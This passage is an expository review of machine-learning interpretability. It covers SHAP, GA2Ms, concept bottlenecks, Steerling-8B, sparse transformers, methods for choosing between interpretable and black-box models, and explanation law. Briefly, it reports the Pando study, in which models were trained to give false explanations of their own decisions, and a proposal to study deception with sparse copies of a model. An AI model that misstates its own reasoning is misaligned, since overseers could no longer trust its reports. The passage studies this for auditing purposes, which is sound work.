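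A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they checked whether an explanation showed in which direction to change a feature and whether it showed if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tables, LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the case sometimes did much better, probably because the tests concerned small changes near the case. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing.

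SHAP values explain how a prediction came to differ from the average, and these results do not make them false. People go wrong when they use them to answer what-if questions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by more than 0.01. Their formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with n random trials is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs of the model give a 92% chance. For ten features that may act together, the auditor needs about 20,000 runs, which is still practical for most models of tabular data. An applicant or outside auditor who cannot run the model cannot use this method.

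Günther and colleagues show that a single explanation can leave the set of possible models as complex as before. This applies to SHAP on decision trees, unless one already knows that the tree is shallow. They find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. SHAP exactly recovers the curves of an additive model, but people could have read those curves without SHAP.

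### How data scientists read the plots

Even an exact explanation is of little use if people misread it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM from the InterpretML package, and five used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model that was about equally accurate. The researchers had prepared six common problems for the participants to find, most of them planted in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

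On average, the participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, and four of the 11 noticed the spike. The participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect, did not know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The GAM users read the plots more accurately than the SHAP users and found the work less demanding. When the plots were rearranged, the GAM users also had less confidence in the model than the SHAP users, as they should have. But people generally rated the model as ready to deploy whichever tool they used,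 and rearranging the plots made no significant difference to this rating. Only 14% gave a neutral rating and 18% a low one. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in the plots meant.

Three of the researchers, including Nori, had developed InterpretML, so an independent comparison of the two tools would be valuable. But their main finding was unfavourable to both tools. Careful people can check exactly how a readable model works, but having such a model doesn't ensure that they will. People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that training helps.

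Later experiments are more encouraging, but their results are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model than when they saw only its output. The explanations helped them follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change, which is the what-if test of intelligibility. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely too heavily on a model, or people performed worse with explanations than without them. A team that plans to show users explanations should therefore test whether they improve users' decisions, since users may feel confident even when they don't.

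## Images, text and language models

The explanations described so far refer to features that people can name, such as age or debt. Image and text models instead receive pixels or a sequence of words, and the features that matter for a prediction are computed inside the network.

### Why pixels make poor features

An additive model needs each feature to mean roughly the same thing in every case. Age does, but the brightness of a pixel does not, because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture. For example, a picture might be a ring of eight pixels, two of them bright. The bright pixels are neighbours in class A and two places apart in class B. If every position on the ring is equally likely, each pixel is bright in a quarter of the cases in both classes. The brightness of any single pixel is then unrelated to the class, so the best-fitting curve for every pixel is flat.

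A GA2M could solve this puzzle with pair terms, but it would have to learn the same pattern eight times, once for each place on the ring. Patterns in real photographs involve far more than two pixels and vary in size, angle and lighting. An image network avoids the repetition by applying the same small detector at every position and combining the results in later layers. The additive models of Kishimoto and colleagues performed almost as well as a neural network on small photographs of clothing, partly because every item in the dataset is centred and shown at the same scale.

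Text is easier when only the presence of words matters. Additive models of word counts were almost as accurate as a neural network at sorting news articles by topic. But such a model can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Using word positions as features instead doesn't help, because the seventh word has no consistent meaning from one text to the next.

The features that networks learn may not match anything people see. Weld and Bansal reproduce a well-known example in which an image classifier's output switches from "panda" to "gibbon" after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice.

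### Who supplies the vocabulary

Highlighting the pixels that influenced a prediction shows which part of the image mattered but not why. A highlighted wing might have mattered for its colour, shape or markings. Distinguishing between these requires an explanation based on concepts, meaning ideas that a person would recognize.

The right concepts to use in an explanation depend on which alternative the person has in mind. In an example from Weld and Bansal, a classifier labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. The colour explains why the answer was not a chickadee, but someone who wonders why it was not denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak.

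Experts can choose the concepts and label examples of each, a language model can propose them, or researchers can search a trained network for patterns and name them afterwards. In each case, the name may not match what it is meant to describe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that people read. An explanation can be exactly right about how the variable affects the output even when the description is wrong.

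### Prototypes and concept bottlenecks

Prototype networks explain by example, so nobody has to name the features they use. A typical one for birds stores parts of training photographs, compares parts of a new photograph with them, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. The explanation might show that a wing in the new photograph resembles a wing in a training photograph. People can read the final sum as they would read a GAM, but a neural network computes the similarities, so a reader can see that two wings were rated as similar without learning whether colour or shape was the reason. Madsen and colleagues mention a recent language model, PRISM, that forms each prediction from a small number of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

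A concept bottleneck model uses names. One part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the image, such as "red breast" or "hooked beak", and a second part predicts the species from those concepts alone:

image → concepts → label

In the original version, which Koh and others introduced in 2020, the second part is a weighted sum. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and it penalizes errors in predicting either.

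A strict bottleneck discards any information the concepts leave out. If two species differ only in their tails and no concept mentions tails, the model cannot separate them, although an ordinary network could. The loss of accuracy depends on the list of concepts, so a figure measured on one task doesn't apply to another. Later designs relax the bottleneck to recover accuracy, for instance by adding a second channel of unnamed concepts. When a prediction relies more on that channel, the named concepts explain less of it.

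A concept's score can also carry information that its name doesn't convey. Suppose two species both have a red breast and no other concept separates them. If training also rewards correct species predictions, the network may learn to output a probability for "red breast" of 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for the other. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part of the model can separate the species with a threshold of 0.925. A bottleneck model that matches an ordinary network's accuracy may therefore rely on information that its explanations omit.

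Leakage matters most when the hidden information is something the model should not use. Zech and colleagues noticed that their chest X-ray network was using the word "portable" in the images, which reflects the type of X-ray machine. A bottleneck of only medical findings has no concept for that word, so the final part could use it only through leakage. One remedy is to train the two parts separately, with the true concept labels as input to the second part. The second part then cannot learn to use small, meaningless differences in the concept scores.

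### Features written by a language model

Labelling thousands of examples by hand for every concept is expensive, and language models can now do much of this work. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and others that used ChatGPT to define the concepts for several text classification tasks. A builder can apply the same idea to an ordinary table:

1. A language model proposes questions about the texts, such as "Does the complaint mention a late delivery?"
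2. It answers every question for every text.
3. The builder fits a logistic regression or GA2M to the answers.

The final model is then as readable as any other additive model with that many features. The answers come from a black box, but a person can check each one by reading the text, which is impossible with a number from a hidden layer. The builder still has to look for questions that amount to asking for the label. If the task is to predict whether a customer will leave, "Does this customer sound likely to leave?" may predict well, but it leaves the whole decision to the language model.

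The largest vocabulary of this kind is Atlas, which Madsen and colleagues built to train their own language model. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model to attach about 500 million tags to them. After removing duplicates, they grouped the remaining 14 million tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged those that meant nearly the same thing. This left 33,732 labels, nearly all for subject matter and the rest for things like tone.

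A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers also tested the names on people. Annotators saw only the words most characteristic of a concept. They judged that the words formed a recognizable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts at most 2.72. The Atlas names are therefore about as good as names written by people, but a sizeable minority of the concepts may not be clear ideas.

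### An interpretable language model

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Madsen and colleagues trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of the model is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. An ordinary language model turns this list directly into a score for every possible token.

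Steerling puts a concept module between the hidden state and the scores. The module rewrites the hidden state as a sum, so the score of each token is also a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from Atlas, and the model learns three times as many unnamed ones on its own during training. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. The remainder is whatever these two groups fail to reproduce. The researchers kept it because removing it hurt performance too much in small-scale tests.

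Unlike most language models, Steerling is trained to fill in hidden tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, which it can complete in any order. It therefore learns to represent a missing token, and one of its explanations relies on this representation. The model provides three kinds of attribution for any passage it writes.

Concept attribution lists how much each concept added to the scores of the chosen tokens. These amounts are exact because they are terms in the sum that gives each score.

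Input attribution estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered. It uses Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes a word from "missing" to its actual value and adds up the effect on the score. The model was trained on the "missing" state, which makes it a better starting point than an arbitrary blank. But the model was not trained on the blends between the two ends of this path, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still limits what people can infer from such values.

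Training data attribution retrieves the most similar passages from an index of about 11 billion. The researchers stress that it measures similarity, not influence, so it can't show whether the model would have written something different if a given passage had been absent.

Steerling is interpretable in a narrower sense than a GA2M. People can see how concepts produce a token, but a conventional transformer determines which concepts are active, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model. After instruction training, the concept module accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions to the scores. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the named concepts account for less. The same training also increased the statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

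Users can edit the model by strengthening or weakening a concept. Unlike an edit to a surrogate, this changes the model that produces the text. Judges scored text on a scale from 0 to 2 for 72 randomly chosen concepts. In an early version, text expressed a concept more strongly after the concept was strengthened in the model than when the prompt asked for it (1.07 against 0.91), but its quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Further training, which included practice at responding to such edits, raised the edited text's scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

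### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size, using average scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
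| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model is described as within about 10% of its peers. That compares it with the peers' average score of 57.8, which two weak older models pull down. The best peer scores almost 16 points higher than the base model. After instruction training, Steerling is 12 points below the average and 22 below the best.

Some of this gap has causes other than interpretability. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling. Steerling's first round of training included little mathematics and code, and it hid too many words near the end, which lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. The other models' results come mostly from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ.

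For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained small models on the same data with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed performance penalty that does not grow with scale. But in their fitted curves for models that write from left to right, adding the module lowers the lowest loss (prediction error) that unlimited computation could reach from 1.86 to 1.19, which would make the interpretable model better in the long run. The researchers think the smallest models distort the curves, because the concept module makes up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but they do not establish how large it is at 8 billion parameters. Measuring that would require training a model of Steerling's size on the same data without the concept module.

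### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a transformer's internals readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then connects to few others, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

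They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could do the task with every other unit held at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

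The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention heads are components that copy information between positions in the text. One attention head later in the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

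Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. Correct predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

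However, each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret by hand, and the researchers had picked circuits that looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to be nearly as efficient.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could describe without choosing a task first. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the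 weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed. In a second pair of models, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in its ordinary counterpart. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no short description that reliably passes. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

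### Looking inside ordinary networks

Most language models have neither a concept module nor sparse weights, so researchers study their hidden states after training. Studying these states requires access to the network itself, which LIME and SHAP do not need.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's hidden states. If a probe can predict an applicant's sex from the hidden states of a model that screens loans, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information that the network did not use, and others in which probes did well even on randomized representations. Newer versions of the method avoid some of these false discoveries, but they still do not reliably show whether a network uses the information it contains.

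Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. They express each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary, and people or language models then name each pattern from the texts that activate it. Researchers have found patterns for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviours relevant to safety. But autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different patterns. In a 2026 study, Korznikov and others found that partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on two common types of test. Madsen and colleagues, who also cite this study, are promoting an alternative to these methods, so they have a reason to stress such failures.

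Circuit tracing goes further and tries to show how patterns in one layer produce patterns in the next. Gao and colleagues credit a 2025 method by Ameisen and others with finding circuits for various behaviours in deployed models. They note that the method does not fully explain why attention heads copy information from one place and not another, though later work has made progress on this. They add that the connections it finds are noisy when researchers look for ones that hold in general, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately.

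### Testing the methods on planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on language models whose decision rules they had set themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. A hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts determined each copy's answers.

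Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to cite a false rule based on other facts, and some learned no explanation. GPT-5.1 then received ten of a copy's decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability method, and wrote down a guess at the copy's rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the share of the copy's decisions on those cases that the second model predicted correctly.

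| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

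Asking the model worked best when it answered honestly, but was worse than no extra help when it did not. Gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to each fact, helped in all three settings, as did the related method of relevance patching. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help, nor did the logit lens, which reads a network's intermediate layers as if they were its output.

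Zhong and colleagues also examined why. Relevance patching gave high scores to the facts in the rule. The scores from the autoencoders and the logit lens hardly depended on whether a fact was in the rule, and the logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was. These two methods may show which facts are in a model's input without showing which ones its output depends on.

Even the successful methods added only a few points. A simple program used no information from inside the model, only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It took a vote among trees that fitted those decisions and scored 78.5% on the copies with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. The methods' advantage shrank when there were more than ten decisions to learn from. An auditor who can run the model freely may gain more from additional test cases than from looking inside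 the model.

The test puts autoencoders and circuit tracing at a disadvantage, because researchers had built those tools for the original Gemma model, before anyone planted the rules. But the planted rules are much simpler than most behaviour an auditor would want to explain. That should have made them easier to find, so the failure is a bad sign for harder cases.

### Models at the frontier

Nobody has built an inherently interpretable model that comes close to the most capable language models. After instruction training, Steerling scores far below LLaMA3 8B, a small model from 2024. Before that training, it solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, a test that leading models had largely solved years earlier. Weight-sparse transformers are further behind, since those that people can interpret have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights.

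For a task that needs the abilities of a frontier model from start to finish, such as writing a large program, post hoc explanation is therefore still the only way to study how the model works inside. When the task is to classify documents or images, a frontier model can instead answer questions about each case, and a readable model can make the final decision from the answers.

Madsen and colleagues believe their results make an interpretable frontier model feasible, but have tested the idea only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models with sparse weights or to use their method to interpret existing ones fully. They suggest training a sparse model to copy an ordinary model's internal computations on one narrow, important type of behaviour, such as deception. In early experiments with a four-layer model, they changed the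 unit for quotation marks in the sparse copy and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

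## How to choose for a given task

A builder rarely has to choose between the two routes in the abstract. It is usually possible to train both kinds of model on the same data and count the errors each one makes. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State who needs the explanation and what they will do with it.
2. Remove features that have no clear meaning or that leak the answer.
3. Fit a sparse linear model, a GA2M, tuned boosted trees and a tabular foundation model to the same training cases.
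4. Measure the gap between the best readable model and the best black box, along with its uncertainty.
5. Find out whether the gap comes from interactions or missing features, and try to close it.
6. Express what remains of the gap in errors, and compare it with the harm that reading the model could prevent.
7. Decide.

### Who needs the explanation

Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to state the goal in detail before they begin, because no single method suits every purpose.

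| Purpose | Typical question | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Is the model using something it should not? | Either route, since developers can rerun the model to check a suspicion |
| Contesting a decision | Why was I refused, and what would change that? | A readable model, or a black box that someone reruns on the proposed changes |
| Audit | Does estimated risk ever fall as debt rises? | A readable model |
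| Science | Does this feature affect the outcome? | Several accurate models of different kinds, followed by an experiment |

People who contest a decision are the most exposed to a misleading explanation, because they usually can't run the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses the applicant a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant might plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming the two extra years won't matter. With a complex model such as a random forest, that assumption can be false even if the advice was correct for a 32-year-old.

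One proposal is for lenders to add a card stating when their advice to refused applicants holds. In the example given, opening a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks would reverse a refusal, but only if the applicant does not also open a checking account. That card explains a single decision tree, and working out such conditions for a large model is likely to be harder.

A field can also agree on its requirements in advance. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, want a pricing model to show the exact effect of every feature and interaction, rank the features by importance and leave out the unimportant ones. They also want smooth curves, and curves that only rise or only fall where insurers expect this. They count a model as interpretable only if it meets every requirement, which leaves less room for argument after the builder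 has seen the results.

### Checking the features

For each feature, the builder should ask whether its value will be available when the model makes a prediction, and whether the outcome could have caused it. The chest scan in the heart-attack survey fails the second test because a heart attack could have led to the scan.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted the survey's features by risk of leakage before they fitted any model. Removing the two most suspect features mattered far more than the choice of model. Cutting the remaining 37 features to the 15 that people could most easily self-report then lowered the EBM's AUC by only about 0.02. A builder who skips the leakage check may spend weeks comparing models that all rely on the same leaked information.

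### Fitting the models on the same cases

The comparison is fair only if every model uses the same training, tuning and test cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used 60% of the respondents for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. They looked at the test results only after making all modelling choices.

The models' probabilities also need to be comparable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained most of their models with extra weight on the rare heart attacks, which made the estimated risks far too high. These estimates were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for the two foundation models, which were trained without the weights. When they refitted the EBM without the weights, its error fell to 0.3 points, so the gap came from the weighting rather than from an advantage of foundation models. Recalibration, which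 maps each model's scores to the rates observed in the tuning data, also brought every model's error to 0.5 points or less.

Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest model and adding complexity gradually. They consider a complex model worth using only if its gain over a simpler one is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a hospital tests the two best models, a black box and a GA2M, on 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a dangerous condition. Each model raises an alarm for the 2,000 patients it considers most at risk. The black box catches 350 of the 500 cases and the GA2M catches 340. All these numbers are invented.

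| True cases | GA2M raises an alarm | GA2M does not |
|---|---|---|
| Black box raises an alarm | 320 | 30 |
| Black box does not | 20 | 130 |

The 450 cases that both models catch or both miss reveal nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 50 cases on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, these would split about evenly, and the test measures how far the actual split is from even:

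(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

If the models were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16), so the hospital has not established that the black box is better.

It also has not established that the models are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the black box catching about 4 fewer cases than the GA2M to catching 24 more. The hospital should therefore decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did for AUC. The GA2M passes if the limit is 25 cases, but the hospital needs more data if the limit is 15. If the proportions stayed the same, about 19,000 patients would be enough to make the difference statistically significant.

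McNemar's test compares two models that are already trained, so it doesn't account for random variation in training. Retraining and comparing both models on several random splits shows whether the same one is consistently more accurate.

### Finding the cause of the gap

The builder can look for the cause by fitting boosted trees limited to combining two features, then three, and so on. If accuracy jumps when the trees can combine three features, the GA2M is probably missing a three-way interaction. The builder can then look for what is common to the patients whom only the black box correctly flags.

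Sometimes the black box is compensating for a feature that the table lacks. For example, three prescriptions together might identify patients on dialysis, although no column records dialysis. A GA2M can't model the interaction among all three, but the builder can add a yes-or-no feature for dialysis, which a doctor can check, and refit the model.

This search should use the tuning cases. If the builder adds features to fix errors on the test patients, the GA2M's test score will overstate its performance, and a fair comparison will need new patients.

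### Pricing the gap in errors

If the ten-case difference is real, the GA2M misses ten more sick patients per 10,000 and raises ten more false alarms. The hospital has to weigh this against the chance that the black box contains an error like the one about asthma, which nobody notices because the test records contain it too.

Suppose such an error would cause 60 additional missed cases per 10,000 patients, and the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its records contain one. Both models would learn it. Let d be the share of such errors that reviewers would find by reading the GA2M but would miss in the black box. Reading the GA2M then saves, on average:

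0.5 × 60 × d = 30d cases

This exceeds ten cases if d is more than one third. If the true gap is 24 cases, the top of the confidence interval, d would have to exceed 80%.

A value of one third is not guaranteed, since the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied missed most of the problems in their models. Doctors who know how their hospital treats patients may do much better. The hospital should therefore choose the GA2M here if it also sets aside time for such doctors to review every curve, because the model's main advantage in this example depends on that review.

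Totals can also hide differences in errors between groups. At a single alarm threshold, the EBM in the heart-attack survey detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had almost the same gap. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to about 1 for both models. Editing the EBM's terms for sex and adjusting its baseline for each group worked equally well, and left a record of exactly what had changed. But all these changes widened the gap between men and women in the share of alarms that were correct, from about 4 points to 7.

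### When the black box wins

Now suppose the black box catches 400 cases and the GA2M still catches 340. Only the black box catches 75 of these cases, and only the GA2M catches 15. McNemar's statistic is 60² / 90 = 40, and a value this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. The confidence interval for the number of additional cases the black box catches is about 42 to 78.

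Even a review that found every hidden error would save only 30 cases on average under the earlier assumptions. If the builder can't close the gap by adding features or interactions, the hospital should use the black box. It can check for suspected errors by running the model on the same patients with and without asthma. It should also monitor results closely, since these checks won't reveal errors nobody has thought of.

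The result depends on guesses about the chance of a hidden error and the harm it would do. If the error would cause 200 missed cases instead of 60, a review that found 60% of such errors would save as many cases as the black box does. Writing the guesses down at least lets doctors and managers dispute them.

### The case for validation in medicine

Some writers reject this weighing and argue that medicine should judge a model mainly by its results. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Doctors accept such treatments because there is evidence that they work. London argues that requiring explanations from an accurate, well-tested model could deprive patients of its accuracy.

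Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar recommendation in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They doubt that current explanation methods can show whether an individual decision is sound, and favour thorough validation on data from inside and outside the hospital. Günther and colleagues cite the paper's observation that people must decide for themselves what an explanation means.

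*Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) lists practical advantages of monitoring a model's performance. Nobody has to understand the model or reveal how it works. Monitoring can also detect small errors that add up over thousands of decisions, such as a slight disparity in loans, which a person reading the model might overlook. It can show when error rates begin to shift. But someone has to decide in advance what to measure, so monitoring may miss a group that nobody expected the model to serve badly. It also doesn't reveal why errors occur.

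The pneumonia case shows a more serious limit, because the asthma error does not hurt a model's accuracy on past records. A hospital might discover such an error only by letting the model decide who receives intensive care, which would harm patients. Aspirin is a poor comparison for such a model, because researchers test drugs by giving them to patients but often test predictive models only on old records. London's argument is strongest for a model that has passed a trial in which it influenced treatment.

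Ghassemi and colleagues criticize post hoc explanations, and Rudin does so on much the same grounds, but this criticism does not apply to a model that people can read directly. A hospital can also validate a GA2M as thoroughly as a black box, so it has to choose between validation and readability only when the black box is clearly more accurate.

### Combining the two

A hospital could use the GA2M for most patients and a black box for the rest. Suppose the GA2M handles the 8,000 patients whose estimates are far from the alarm threshold, and the black box handles the other 2,000. Those 2,000 would get only a post hoc explanation instead of a complete one. Decisions about them are also the most open to dispute, because a small change in the estimate could change the decision.

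These patients may come mostly from one group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested a rule that refers people to a clinician when the model can't confidently rule out either answer. It referred 3.5% of adults under 40 but 58.6% of those aged 60 and over. If the referred cases went to a black box instead of a clinician, most younger people would receive full explanations while most older people, who have the highest risk, would not.

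Another design keeps the GA2M for everyone and fits a black box only to its errors:

log-odds = GA2M total + black-box correction

Laub and colleagues report that researchers in insurance have most often made neural networks more interpretable by combining them with a classical pricing model. One way is to fit the network to the classical model's errors.

For example, a patient whose GA2M total is −0.5 has a predicted risk of 38%, and a correction of +0.8 raises it to 57%. The curves and heat maps account exactly for the 38%, but nothing explains the increase. Unlike the previous design, this one leaves part of every prediction unexplained, though everyone can see how large that part is.

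The builder can cap the correction, for instance at 0.2 in either direction. The GA2M alone then determines the decision for every patient whose total is more than 0.2 from the alarm threshold. A tighter cap makes more decisions fully explainable but limits how much the black box can improve accuracy.

Retraining the black-box correction in such a model can undo an edit to the GA2M. Suppose a doctor removes the asthma term and the builder then retrains the correction. Asthmatic patients in the records rarely died, so the edited GA2M overestimates their risk compared with the records, and the correction will learn to lower it again. The edit would appear in the curves but have little effect on the predictions. To prevent this, the builder can withhold the asthma feature from the correction, although other features may partly stand in for it.

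A more limited option is to guarantee one property of a black box. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe models in which raising a chosen feature, such as income in a credit model, can never lower the score. An auditor can rely on this guarantee without reading the model, but everything else about the model remains unexplained. They warn that such guarantees can make predictions less accurate.

### What the law requires

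The main US and EU rules on these decisions require reasons or explanations, or recommend controls, but none requires an inherently interpretable model. They leave the choice of model to the organization that uses it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed in a circular that this applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB added in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate them.

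The CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which removes the duty. One abolishes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Lenders therefore have one less legal reason to audit their models for such effects.

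Bank regulators have also loosened their guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced a framework from 2011. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It treats complexity as a source of risk, but it mentions "interpretability measures" only as one way, along with comparison to other models, to check a model when examining its theoretical basis is less practical. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

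In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the related rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. These rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which is one reason many scholars doubt their effect, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

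In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to information entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. A lender with a GA2M would therefore also have to explain its curves in words.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that consumer credit therefore falls under the Consumer Credit Directive, which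 entitles borrowers to an explanation of the logic and risks of automated processing in a credit assessment.

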